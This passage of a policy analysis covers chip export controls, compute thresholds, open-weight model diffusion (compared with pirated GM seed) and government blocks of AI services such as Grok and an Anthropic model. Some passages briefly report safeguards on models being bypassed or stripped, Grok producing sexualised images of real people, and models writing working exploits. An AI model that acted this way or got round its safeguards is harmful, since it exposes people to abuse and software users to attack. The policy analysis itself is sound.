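The United States soon stopped relying on either government. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed an American licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia or Brazil, or to move them within those countries. American-owned users are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the same rule covers renting. Suppliers need a licence if they know a data centre will use their chips to provide "significant" compute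 to companies headquartered in China. Data centres already providing such compute have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The rule measures compute by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the rule's limit of 12 million equals about 760 H100s. The rule adds together the chips in linked data centres, because a customer could otherwise spread its work over several small sites.

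The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports the Commerce Department's explanation that remote computing in third countries should not be a way around existing limits. The host states object to the economic cost. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warned that the exemption could favour American cloud companies over others operating in Thailand. In Malaysia, bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres had stalled before the rule appeared.

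Singapore, which has strict export controls, received the same treatment as Thailand. That could weaken other countries' incentive to improve enforcement, unless American officials grant licences faster to those that do.

### Does the region lack capacity or will?

Fulcrum argues that for many governments in the region "the real constraint is not political will but institutional capacity". The argument rests largely on the difficulty of tracing corporate ownership. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries need a licence for advanced chips wherever they are based (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026). Applying this rule requires finding out who ultimately owns each customer. The owner may be hidden behind several holding companies in places that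 publish little about ownership, and may change after a merger. Many regulators lack the staff to trace this.

This is persuasive about tracing owners, but less so about what Malaysia had left undone. A ministry needs few experts to require data centres to report their customers. Checking the reports would be hard, but until November 2026 the government had not asked for any. It also had a strong reason not to ask, because data centres brought in 95.8 billion ringgit in the first half of 2026, nearly 44 percent of the investment Malaysia approved. Malaysia tightened its rules in 2025 when American pressure grew, and in November 2026 it was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to 박 (2026), in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*.

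Holland's idea of forbearance does not quite apply to Malaysia, because a government cannot forbear from enforcing another country's law. Malaysia had adopted only the part of the American ban that burdened it least, and renting chips to a Chinese customer broke no Malaysian rule.

Enforcement capacity isn't enough either. Megaspeed is based in Singapore, the best-equipped of these states, and the Super Micro servers allegedly got past American officials. Singapore's authorities say the United States gave them limited help when they investigated Megaspeed in 2025. The evidence that Malaysia lacks the will to enforce is stronger than Fulcrum acknowledges, and a poorer country would probably lack both the will and the capacity.

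### Making suppliers check

Chip makers and server companies learn about an order long before customs officers can inspect the shipment. In 2023, one company's compliance staff stopped a $170 million order for 750 servers. Prosecutors say three business partners had arranged the order through fake buyers in Thailand. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services.

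A supplier earns the same from a server whether it stays in Malaysia or goes on to China, so it has little financial reason to check. Bangladesh's phone companies had a similar reason not to look for SIM boxes. Under American law, an exporter faces criminal penalties only for a wilful violation, so a company that asks fewer questions is safer from prosecution. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that the company knew, but Grunewald and Fist report that it has been reluctant to do so.

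Larger penalties could change this. In February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials, which makes chip-making equipment, $252 million for illegally shipping $126 million of goods to China. If a supplier made a 50 percent profit on such sales, a fine of twice their value would deter it once the chance of getting caught passed 25 percent. Epoch's central guess for the chance of detection is also 25 percent, so a fine of this size may be about large enough if the authorities impose it every time they catch a supplier.

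A US rule of January 2026, published in the Federal Register, lets companies export certain chips to China under licence if the recipient screens its remote users. Jack Burnham, who wrote the CyberScoop article, wants Congress to require closer checks on customers inside the United States as well. Nvidia says its own checks have led to prosecutions, that it gives no service or support to smuggled systems, and that enforcement is already "rigorous and effective". Losing support probably matters more for a large cluster, which needs frequent repairs and software updates, than for a few servers in a university.

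### Chips that report their location

Grunewald and Fist also propose verifying where chips are. One way is to time a chip's reply to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a 5-millisecond round trip means the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because the connection may just be poor.

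Having chips report their location is the most attractive remedy for a weak state, because the supplier can find missing chips without help from local inspectors. This would make chips a little more like Starlink's dishes, which the company can locate remotely. But a chip stops reporting if its owner disconnects it from the internet. Someone then has to visit the site, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot freely investigate inside China. Location reporting would also not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Malaysia, because those chips are where they should be.

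Grunewald and Fist think BIS could already make regular location reports a condition of export licences. Since November 2026, far more shipments to Southeast Asia have needed a licence, so BIS could apply that condition widely. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would make location checks compulsory, was still before Congress in May 2026.

### Registers and customs officers

A register would record each large data centre, its chips and its main customers. Grunewald and Fist recommended a chip register that would require companies to notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of owner. BIS could then ask the last recorded owner to account for a missing chip. Exporters must report exempt shipments to American-owned users, but these reports cover only part of this information. Seer and Tseng suggest that Malaysia and the United States jointly require data centres to disclose their suppliers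 and final customers, and that the two countries list trusted sites.

A register of data centres suits a state with few inspectors, because large sites are easy to find and their owners want to keep receiving chips. Small sites are harder to find, as they were with cryptocurrency mining. If the register covers only sites above a certain size, owners have a reason to keep their sites below it.

More money for enforcement would help, though mostly in Washington at first. The federal government spent $122 million on enforcing export controls in 2025, about a twentieth of the sum in the Super Micro case. In mid-2025 BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Congress has since added $44 million, and the Trump administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 posts for 2027, which would double the workforce.

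Customs officers in transit countries could catch more smuggled chips if they had better tips. A foreign government that knows of a suspicious sender can tell an airport which crates to open, which costs far less than searching at random. Without tips, the Chilean fish study suggests that officers should vary when and where they inspect. But making smuggling unprofitable would require stopping 22 to 51 percent of shipments, and no plausible number of inspections would achieve that, so customs work can support checks by suppliers but not replace them.

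### Why limits on training compute weaken

Even an agreement that tracked every large data centre would need a rule about what developers may do there. Most existing rules set thresholds by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and an American rule of January 2025 set its threshold at 10²⁶ (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The American government never enforced that rule and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

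The number of operations used to train a model is fairly easy to estimate from the number of chips and the time they run, so a limit on operations appeals to people designing inspections. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which favoured such limits, acknowledged this problem. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

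The table applies that rate to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, assuming that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and that training lasts 90 days.

| Years from now | Operations for the same ability | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 890 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 |

The 72 servers that Malaysia seized in June 2026 probably held about 576 chips. On these assumptions, a shipment of that size would be far too small for the job now but more than large enough in three years. An inspection system that can find only big sites would miss that many chips. The calculation assumes that the chips' owner also learns the newest methods, which the leading companies try to keep secret.

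Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders, he wrote, had usually overestimated the figure. The American threshold of 2025 would therefore have missed most of these models. He added that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent gains in ability, though compute was still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

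backslashN took this as very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute, since dangerous models might soon fit on chips that nobody monitors. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, pointed out that Kaplan's statement covered most of the models and not necessarily the strongest. Nesov guessed that one of those took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If recent methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶, or about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. On that view large data centres are still worth monitoring, but the time this buys is short.

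Developers have also changed how they train models. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, used to account for 90 to 99 percent of the operations. Developers now also use a lot of computing power to generate artificial training data and to have models learn from other models, and the usual count of operations often leaves this out.

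Better algorithms give regulators a reason to lower a threshold on computing operations each year. But the number of models above any fixed threshold keeps growing, so Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either supervise a great many models or raise the threshold. Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

Kaplan was responding to a different idea from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki suggested that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss falls as models improve, whether because of more chips or better algorithms, so a limit based on it would remain effective as efficiency rises. But pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns in later training, and Kaplan says any complete system would have to make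 up for such drawbacks.

Measuring a model's loss has a further disadvantage for a weakly governed state, because inspectors need access to the model. They can count servers or read an electricity meter without the owner's help.

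## Restricting model weights, and the precedent of copied seeds

Limits on chips and data centres can only work before a model exists. Training produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has that file and a suitable computer can run the model without the developer's involvement. Some developers keep the file private and sell access over the internet, while others publish it as an open-weight model for anyone to download.

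### What a copy costs

Two Chinese models from 2026 show the range of sizes. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. It was one of the year's most popular releases on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*. Kimi K3, the largest model from the start-up Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the company's description, *Kimi K3*. The sizes below assume about four bits per parameter, a common form of compression that slightly reduces accuracy.

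| | Qwen3.8-27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| File size | about 14 gigabytes | about 1.5 terabytes |
| Download at 100 megabits a second | 19 minutes | 33 hours |
| Equipment to run it | Gaming computer with a 24-gigabyte graphics card | Server with eight Nvidia B300 chips |

The smaller file fits on a phone's memory card and the larger one on a portable hard drive, so people can share either one offline. The server is a much bigger obstacle. As a rough guide to the price, the 30 AI servers that Malaysian customs officers seized in October 2026 were worth about $400,000 each.

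Seizing copies of a model does less good than seizing mining machines, because people can replace the lost copies from the ones that remain. Suppose police erase 990 of the 1,000 copies in a country. If everyone who still has the file gives it to one new person a month, there will be 1,280 copies after seven months.

Publishing a model's weights also ends the developer's control over it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a company can do while it hosts its own model, such as monitoring for abuse, cutting off a user, updating the safeguards or withdrawing the model. None of this works on a downloaded copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. OpenAI could not recall its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had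 over 3 million downloads a month, though automated systems often download the same file many times.

### Cotton in Gujarat

Genetically modified seed is the closest precedent for model weights, because its users could copy it. Bt cotton carries a bacterial gene that makes the plant poisonous to bollworms, the crop's main pest in India. Monsanto, the American company that developed the gene, was still waiting for Indian approval when bollworms destroyed whole fields in Gujarat in the summer of 2001. Fields of a hybrid called Navbharat 151 survived. According to Mother Jones' *Biotech's Black Market*, Monsanto's Indian partner, Mahyco, tested the plants and found the gene.

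A local firm, Navbharat Seeds, had registered the hybrid as ordinary cotton. The government barred the firm from the cotton seed business and prosecuted it. On 26 March 2002, a day after farmers rallied to demand Bt cotton, the government approved three hybrids from Mahyco and Monsanto's joint venture. *Whose Numbers Count?* (Herring 2007) describes the approval as largely a fait accompli, because Gujarat and Maharashtra had already given in to the farmers.

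The approval did not cover the copies, which continued to spread. *The Spread of Illegal Transgenic Cotton Varieties in India* (Ramaswami, Pray and Lalitha, 2011) estimated the area planted with illegal varieties from industry sources and newspaper reports.

| Year | Approved Bt cotton (million hectares) | Illegal Bt cotton (million hectares) | Illegal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 57% |
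| 2003 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 74% |
| 2004 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 62% |
| 2005 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 61% |
| 2006 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 31% |
| 2007 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 16% |

Price probably explains much of this. In 2005 Herring found legal seed selling in Gujarat for 1,450 to 1,800 rupees a packet, illegal seed from local producers for 300 to 500, and seed saved from an earlier crop for 10. In 2006 the state of Andhra Pradesh imposed price controls that halved the price of legal seed, and other states followed. The area planted with illegal seed then shrank, while the area planted with legal seed grew nearly fivefold in two years. This resembles what happened to phone calls in Pakistan after the price fell. But regulators were also approving dozens of new hybrids, so farmers had more legal seed to choose from. In a 2007 survey of 200 growers in Gujarat, illegal seed still covered 60 percent of the cotton area.

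Researchers disagree about whether the government could have stopped the copying. Herring's paper *Stealth Seeds* (2007) describes farmers saving, crossing and exchanging seed in a trade that "defies surveillance and control of firms and states". Ramaswami and colleagues think the government could have controlled the trade. Seed saved from a hybrid gives a weaker crop, so farmers who want the best yields need fresh hybrid seed every year. Producing it takes about ten times as much labour as ordinary cotton growing, because workers pollinate the flowers by hand. Ramaswami and colleagues found that the trade was run by a loose network of seed companies, growers and agents, many of whom had once grown seed for Navbharat.

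State governments could legally raid these producers and seize their stock. The law exempted exchange between farmers, so sellers used plain packets and gave no receipts. Ramaswami and colleagues suggest that state governments ignored the trade because farmers were profiting from it, which would make their inaction a case of forbearance.

Herring's own evidence partly supports them, because two similar illegal hybrids in Andhra Pradesh disappeared from sale after the authorities acted. But raids on producers would not have reached farmers who saved their own seed. When Andhra Pradesh later banned two of the official hybrids, some farmers took a bus to the neighbouring state to buy them.

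The pattern has continued with a newer, weedkiller-tolerant type of cotton that India has not approved. Down To Earth's *Silent spread* reports a survey of more than 80 farming households in Madhya Pradesh in which nearly half admitted to obtaining such seed, although all of them knew it was probably illegal.

### Soybeans in southern Brazil

Soybeans are harder to control than hybrid cotton because saved seed grows as well as the original. Court rulings from 1998 blocked commercial planting of Monsanto's weedkiller-tolerant soybeans in Brazil, but the beans were legal in Argentina. Farmers in Rio Grande do Sul, Brazil's southernmost state, planted seed smuggled across the border. Brazilians called the beans "Maradona", after the Argentine footballer, according to the campaign group GRAIN. If a farmer sows 60 kilograms on a hectare and harvests 2.4 tonnes, the harvest is enough to sow 40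 hectares. If the whole crop is replanted each season, the third harvest could sow 64,000 hectares.

From 1999 the state government of Rio Grande do Sul tried to keep out genetically modified crops and sent inspectors to farms, but farmers resisted. By 2003 Brazil had about 3 million hectares of genetically modified soybeans, mostly in that state. The federal government could either destroy much of the state's harvest or allow it. In March 2003 it let farmers sell the crop, and in September it let them plant saved seed for another season. A law of March 2005 made these permissions permanent.

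Police raids did not stop the copying in Argentina either. GRAIN reports that police raided sellers in 2001, after Monsanto demanded action against unlicensed seed, but farmers kept selling seed they had saved.

Monsanto eventually found a better way to collect royalties in Brazil. *Taking Monsanto to court* describes the private collection systems the company set up there and in India, adapted to each crop. Brazilian soybean farmers paid when they delivered their harvest. They could copy the seed at home, but they had to sell tonnes of beans to the few companies that bought and stored grain.

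### Where the comparison fails

Model weights are harder to control than seeds in most respects. A file can be copied in minutes or hours without losing quality, while a farmer waits months for each new generation of seed. Inspectors can test a leaf from any field, but they can't distinguish encrypted weights on a laptop from any other encrypted file. Farmers also have to take their crop to a grain buyer, where it can be checked, and a model's output doesn't have to pass through a similar checkpoint. Monsanto wanted governments to stop farmers from copying its seeds, whereas developers of open-weight models invite copying.

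The largest models, however, need expensive equipment, and all models go out of date. A farmer could plant Navbharat 151 for years, but a company that wants the best model has to download a new one every few months. If developers stopped publishing new models, existing copies would gradually lose their commercial value. They could remain just as dangerous, since a model that can write attacks on old software is useful to attackers as long as people run that software.

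Legalising the copied cotton seeds was also tolerable because they carried a gene that had passed India's safety tests, and Ramaswami and colleagues saw no obvious biosafety problem. If a model could help someone make a weapon, legalising the model because millions of people already had it would not remove the danger.

### What the host state can still act on

A host state can order network operators to block Hugging Face, but that would cut off more than three million public models to stop one. Moonshot AI also offers Kimi K3 through ModelScope, a Chinese site. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model themselves, which would deter many casual users with bad intentions. An opinion article in Tech Policy Press argues that an American ban would work because people need either a download site or a cloud company. That is plausible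 for Kimi K3 but much less so for Qwen3.8-27B, which somebody can receive on a memory card and run at home. A poor country also has far less influence over American cloud companies than the United States does.

Local firms that build services on open models are easier to regulate, because a bank or phone company that offers a chatbot could lose its licence. But inspectors might struggle to identify the model, because the firm can give the chatbot its own name. The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) that Chinese companies give weights away to sell the services around them. A government could restrict those services even if it could not stop the downloads.

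Government offices are the simplest target for a ban, because officials can write the rule into purchasing contracts and check the bills. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes US bans on government purchases of Chinese models but no general ban. These purchasing bans provide little evidence about use by everyone else. The American rule of January 2025 that set a computing threshold also covered exports of unpublished weights but exempted published ones. No low-capacity state appears to have banned published weights, so there are no results to measure.

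Servers are the last thing left for a host state to control. A country with only a few machines that can run Kimi K3 could register their owners when the machines arrive. In the formula for the fall in use, the share passing through intermediaries would then be high for the largest models and close to zero for small ones. But users of the large models could pay a company abroad to run them, so a country that bans weights would also need to ban foreign AI services.

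### How quickly the hardware barrier shrinks

Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill. According to Epoch, electricity, computing power, batteries and DNA sequencing never got cheaper that quickly.

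Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a five- to tenfold fall each year. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or about threefold a year. Prices can also rise, as when the Chinese company DeepSeek at least doubled its output prices in August 2026.

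The table applies the lowest and highest of these average rates to a $400,000 server.

| Years from now | Cost falls threefold a year | Cost falls 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| 1 | $133,000 | $31,000 |
| 2 | $44,000 | $2,400 |
| 3 | $15,000 | $180 |

At the higher rate, in two years the equipment to run a model as good as Kimi K3 would cost about as much as a gaming computer. The price of a machine will probably fall more slowly than the cost of answering a question, because companies can also save money by sharing each server among more customers.

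However, evidence from small models suggests that the price barrier falls quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models from a year or less earlier. A government that relies on the price of servers to keep a capability out of reach may therefore succeed for only a year or two.

### How far open models trail closed ones

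The delay before a capability becomes downloadable matters as much as the price of hardware. On Epoch AI's general index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a wider gap in hacking ability, at six to seven months in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months in July (Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

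Epoch's figures, which put the average gap at about three months in October 2025, do not support Hedlin's claim that it is narrowing. The true gap may also be larger. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and found that the gap was almost twice as large on the private ones. Some of the private tests may have exaggerated it, because they ran open models through outside companies whose software had faults.

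On these figures, a dangerous ability would be available to anyone with a server four to eight months after it first appeared in a closed model, and to anyone with a good gaming computer perhaps a year or so after that first appearance. A low-capacity state could use the delay to repair its own systems, but could not easily extend it.

### Before release

Developers and their home states can extend it, because they can act while few copies exist. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. This is a reason to release a very capable model through a hosted service first and publish its weights only after outsiders have tested it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes tiers in which the evidence of a model's safety determines how openly its developer may release it.

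There can be very little public warning before a model's weights are released. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The Chinese government could have stopped the release during those eleven days with an order to one company, but by 28 July no government could stop it.

Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so efforts to restrict model weights depend most on China's decisions. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. The United States was moving towards voluntary reviews of advanced models but planned to exempt lower-cost open ones, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

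China could not cut off the supply of open model weights by itself, because a single developer elsewhere that publishes its weights can supply everyone. The French company Mistral, for example, released the weights of a trillion-parameter model in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

### The dispute over open release

Few people in this debate want to ban all open weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* would keep only the most capable systems closed. According to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that his company had never advocated a ban, but that all models should undergo mandatory safety tests before release. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it could gain from limits on open competitors. Özcan is sharper in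 *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, calling each new release "another uncontrolled experiment on the public" unless standards improve.

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. Defenders can use the same model to find weaknesses, but a country with few engineers will often be slow to install the fixes.

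More than 230 companies and organisations have signed an industry letter in favour of open models, according to the blog post *Responsibility follows control*. The letter, published by Microsoft (2026), argues that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure, and that open models let many more researchers find and repair faults. Many of the signatories also have a commercial interest. Nvidia, whose chief executive signed, sells chips to people who run open models.

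For poorer countries, the main argument for open models is access. People can use an open model without a foreign company's permission and, if the model is small enough, without an internet connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on their phones. Developers can also adapt open models to languages that big companies neglect. It is harder to establish how much poor countries depend on open models, and Mozilla's survey of developers gives no figures for Africa. In the regions it covers, the most common complaint about open models is the cost of computing, so people may not be able to afford to run a model even if its weights are free.

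Limits on the most capable models would not affect the cassava app. But if costs keep falling, phones will eventually run models as capable as those governments might restrict today. A fixed limit would then cover the cheap models that poorer countries use most. A limit that rose as the best models improved would allow the release of abilities once thought too dangerous to publish, so raising it makes sense only if defences have improved in the meantime.

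The blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts that governments will ban open-weight AI if hackers use it to cause billions of dollars in damage, long before the damage becomes catastrophic. Such a ban could stop the next release but would not remove the model that caused the damage. The countries least able to repair their computers would be exposed to that model the longest.

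## Restricting AI services: blocks by the user's state and cutoffs by the supplier

An AI service is a model that runs on its provider's computers and that customers reach over the internet. The government of a country where people use the service can order network operators to block it. The provider can also cut people off, sometimes because its own government orders it to. A developer that keeps its weights private can therefore take a model away from people who already use it, which nobody can do with a downloaded file. In January 2026 three Southeast Asian governments blocked the chatbot Grok, and in June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its two newest models.

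### Three governments block Grok

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, available through its own site and app or inside Musk's social network, X. In early January 2026, users were getting it to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexual images. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reports that the company limited image generation to paying users, but that critics thought this did not fully solve the problem.

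Malaysia's regulator first wrote to X to demand stronger safeguards. According to the national news agency, Bernama (2026), the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, called the company's response unsatisfactory. In its replies of 7 and 9 January, X relied mainly on users to report bad images. The regulator told Bernama that the replies did not address the risks in the tool's design.

Indonesia blocked Grok on Saturday 10 January, and Malaysia blocked it the next day. The Philippine telecommunications regulator blocked it nationwide within 24 hours of a government directive, according to BitPinas' *CICC to Lift Ban on Grok AI*. Trajano (2026) points out in *Grok* that all three governments had already blocked sites over pornography, gambling or illegal sales, so they had the laws and procedures to act quickly.

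| | Indonesia | Malaysia | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block began | 10 January | 11 January | 16 January |
| Access returned | From 1 February | 23 January | 21 January |
| Length | 22 days | 12 days | 5 days |
| What the company offered | A written commitment to improve the service and prevent misuse | Extra safety measures, which the regulator did not describe | Removal of the image-manipulation tools |

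ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) says Indonesia restored access by 26 January. But *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*, from the state news agency ANTARA, shows that the ministry began restoring access only on 1 February.

Many people in these countries could still reach Grok during the blocks. The operators used DNS blocking, which could not have blocked Grok inside X without blocking the whole social network, because the two share a domain name there. Fahmi said Malaysia's restriction did not extend to X.

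### What the blocks achieved

The block was a weak way to stop Malaysians from using Grok. But Trajano reports that all three governments had said they would restore access once the companies complied with local law and strengthened their safeguards. The blocks worked much better as a way to press for those changes, since each government had a promise from the company within about three weeks.

It is less clear that the blocks led to the promises, because X was also under pressure elsewhere. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation in the same week that could lead to a fine of up to 10 percent of X's global revenue or a court order to block the site. The European Union, India and France were also scrutinising Grok. In mid-January X announced new limits on Grok's images, some of which applied worldwide.

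The best evidence that the blocks mattered comes from Malaysia. Before the block, X answered the regulator with letters that the minister called pro forma. Ten days into the block, company representatives met Malaysian officials to discuss safeguards, and Malaysia restored access two days later. Pressure from other countries was also growing during those two weeks, so the block was probably only part of the reason X met with officials.

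It is also uncertain whether the company kept its promises. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a test by nine Reuters reporters. They gave the chatbot photographs of themselves and each other, all clothed, and asked for sexual or humiliating versions. Grok produced them for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January (82 percent) and for 29 of 43 in late January (67 percent). With so few prompts, the drop could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every similar request.

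Grok may have behaved differently in Manila, because the reporters were in Britain and the United States and X had promised stricter limits in places where such images are illegal. A Philippine official said his agency had checked the safeguards and was satisfied. Malaysia restored access without saying what X had changed, according to the Nigerian broadcaster Channels TV. Any regulator could repeat the reporters' test with a few phones in an afternoon, so even a low-capacity state can check this kind of promise.

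The company could easily meet these demands by limiting one feature of one product, and it had a reason to because the governments were offering to restore access. A government that wanted to ban Grok permanently would have had nothing to offer in return. Nigeria's suspension of Twitter also ended with an agreement, unlike Uganda's block on Facebook.

Indonesia kept some bargaining power after it ended its block on Grok. It restored access "conditionally" and said it would keep supervising the service, according to a news story on LexisNexis. The threat to block Grok again is credible because the first block took so little effort.

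### The American order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, the company received a US government order to suspend access for every foreign national. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). That evening the company switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

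On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Axios, 2026, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's own products, but customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer.

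Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the likely legal basis for the order is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. This law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports, and the department has often done so for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Nobody had used this power as broadly before the order. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) notes that the order stretched rules about transferring technology to cover merely using it.

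Nationality is very hard for an online service to check. An internet address or a payment card suggests which country a customer is in, but it doesn't distinguish a French engineer in Chicago from her American neighbour. Forrester's *Total Recall* explains that Anthropic would have needed citizenship details for its employees and subscribers. It would also have had to ensure that resellers of the model and their customers enforced the same nationality rule.

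Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 30 million are American, and a quick check guesses citizenship correctly 95 percent of the time. The check would wrongly shut out 1.5 million Americans and leave 3.5 million foreigners with access, each of them a possible violation. A company that has to comply the same evening will find it safer to switch the model off.

### The reasons on each side

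The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software weaknesses and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials feared that hostile users could use the hacking abilities that the safeguards were supposed to block.

Anthropic had itself described an earlier version of Mythos as too dangerous for general release. The security researcher Peter Girnus said a company that calls its product a munition should expect that "eventually a government takes you at your word" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

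Anthropic replied that the method gave attackers nothing new. In its own tests, every model could write the same code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the cutoff did little to keep that ability from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other researchers could repeat the test. The company also warned that the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry, because no developer can yet make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law to set out a clear, public procedure.

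The government had not published the order or its reasons when Just Security wrote its analysis, which left room for other explanations. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* linked the order to a method that someone had posted on X on 10 June. Others suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. *Who pulls the plug*, by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that a federal judge had found that earlier measures against the company appeared punitive. None of this establishes the motive for the June order.

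Like the Grok blocks, the order ended with changes to the product. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says stops the reported method in over 99 percent of cases, and it promised to give officials earlier access to powerful new models. Anthropic had strong reasons to cooperate, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors would worry about a company whose products the government might switch off again.

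### What lawful users lost

The American order stopped far more lawful use than the Grok blocks did. An Indonesian who used Grok to draft letters could still open it inside X or use another chatbot. Fable 5 became unavailable to all its users, and GitHub Copilot, a popular programming tool, withdrew it the same day, according to Centric DXB's *Three Days From Launch to Recall*.

The damage was smaller than it would have been for an older product. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have depended on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. Computer security professionals had the strongest complaint. According to the website corsummit, security experts including Bruce Schneier and Alex Stamos wrote in an open letter that it was dangerous to take the best tools from defenders while their adversaries were advancing.

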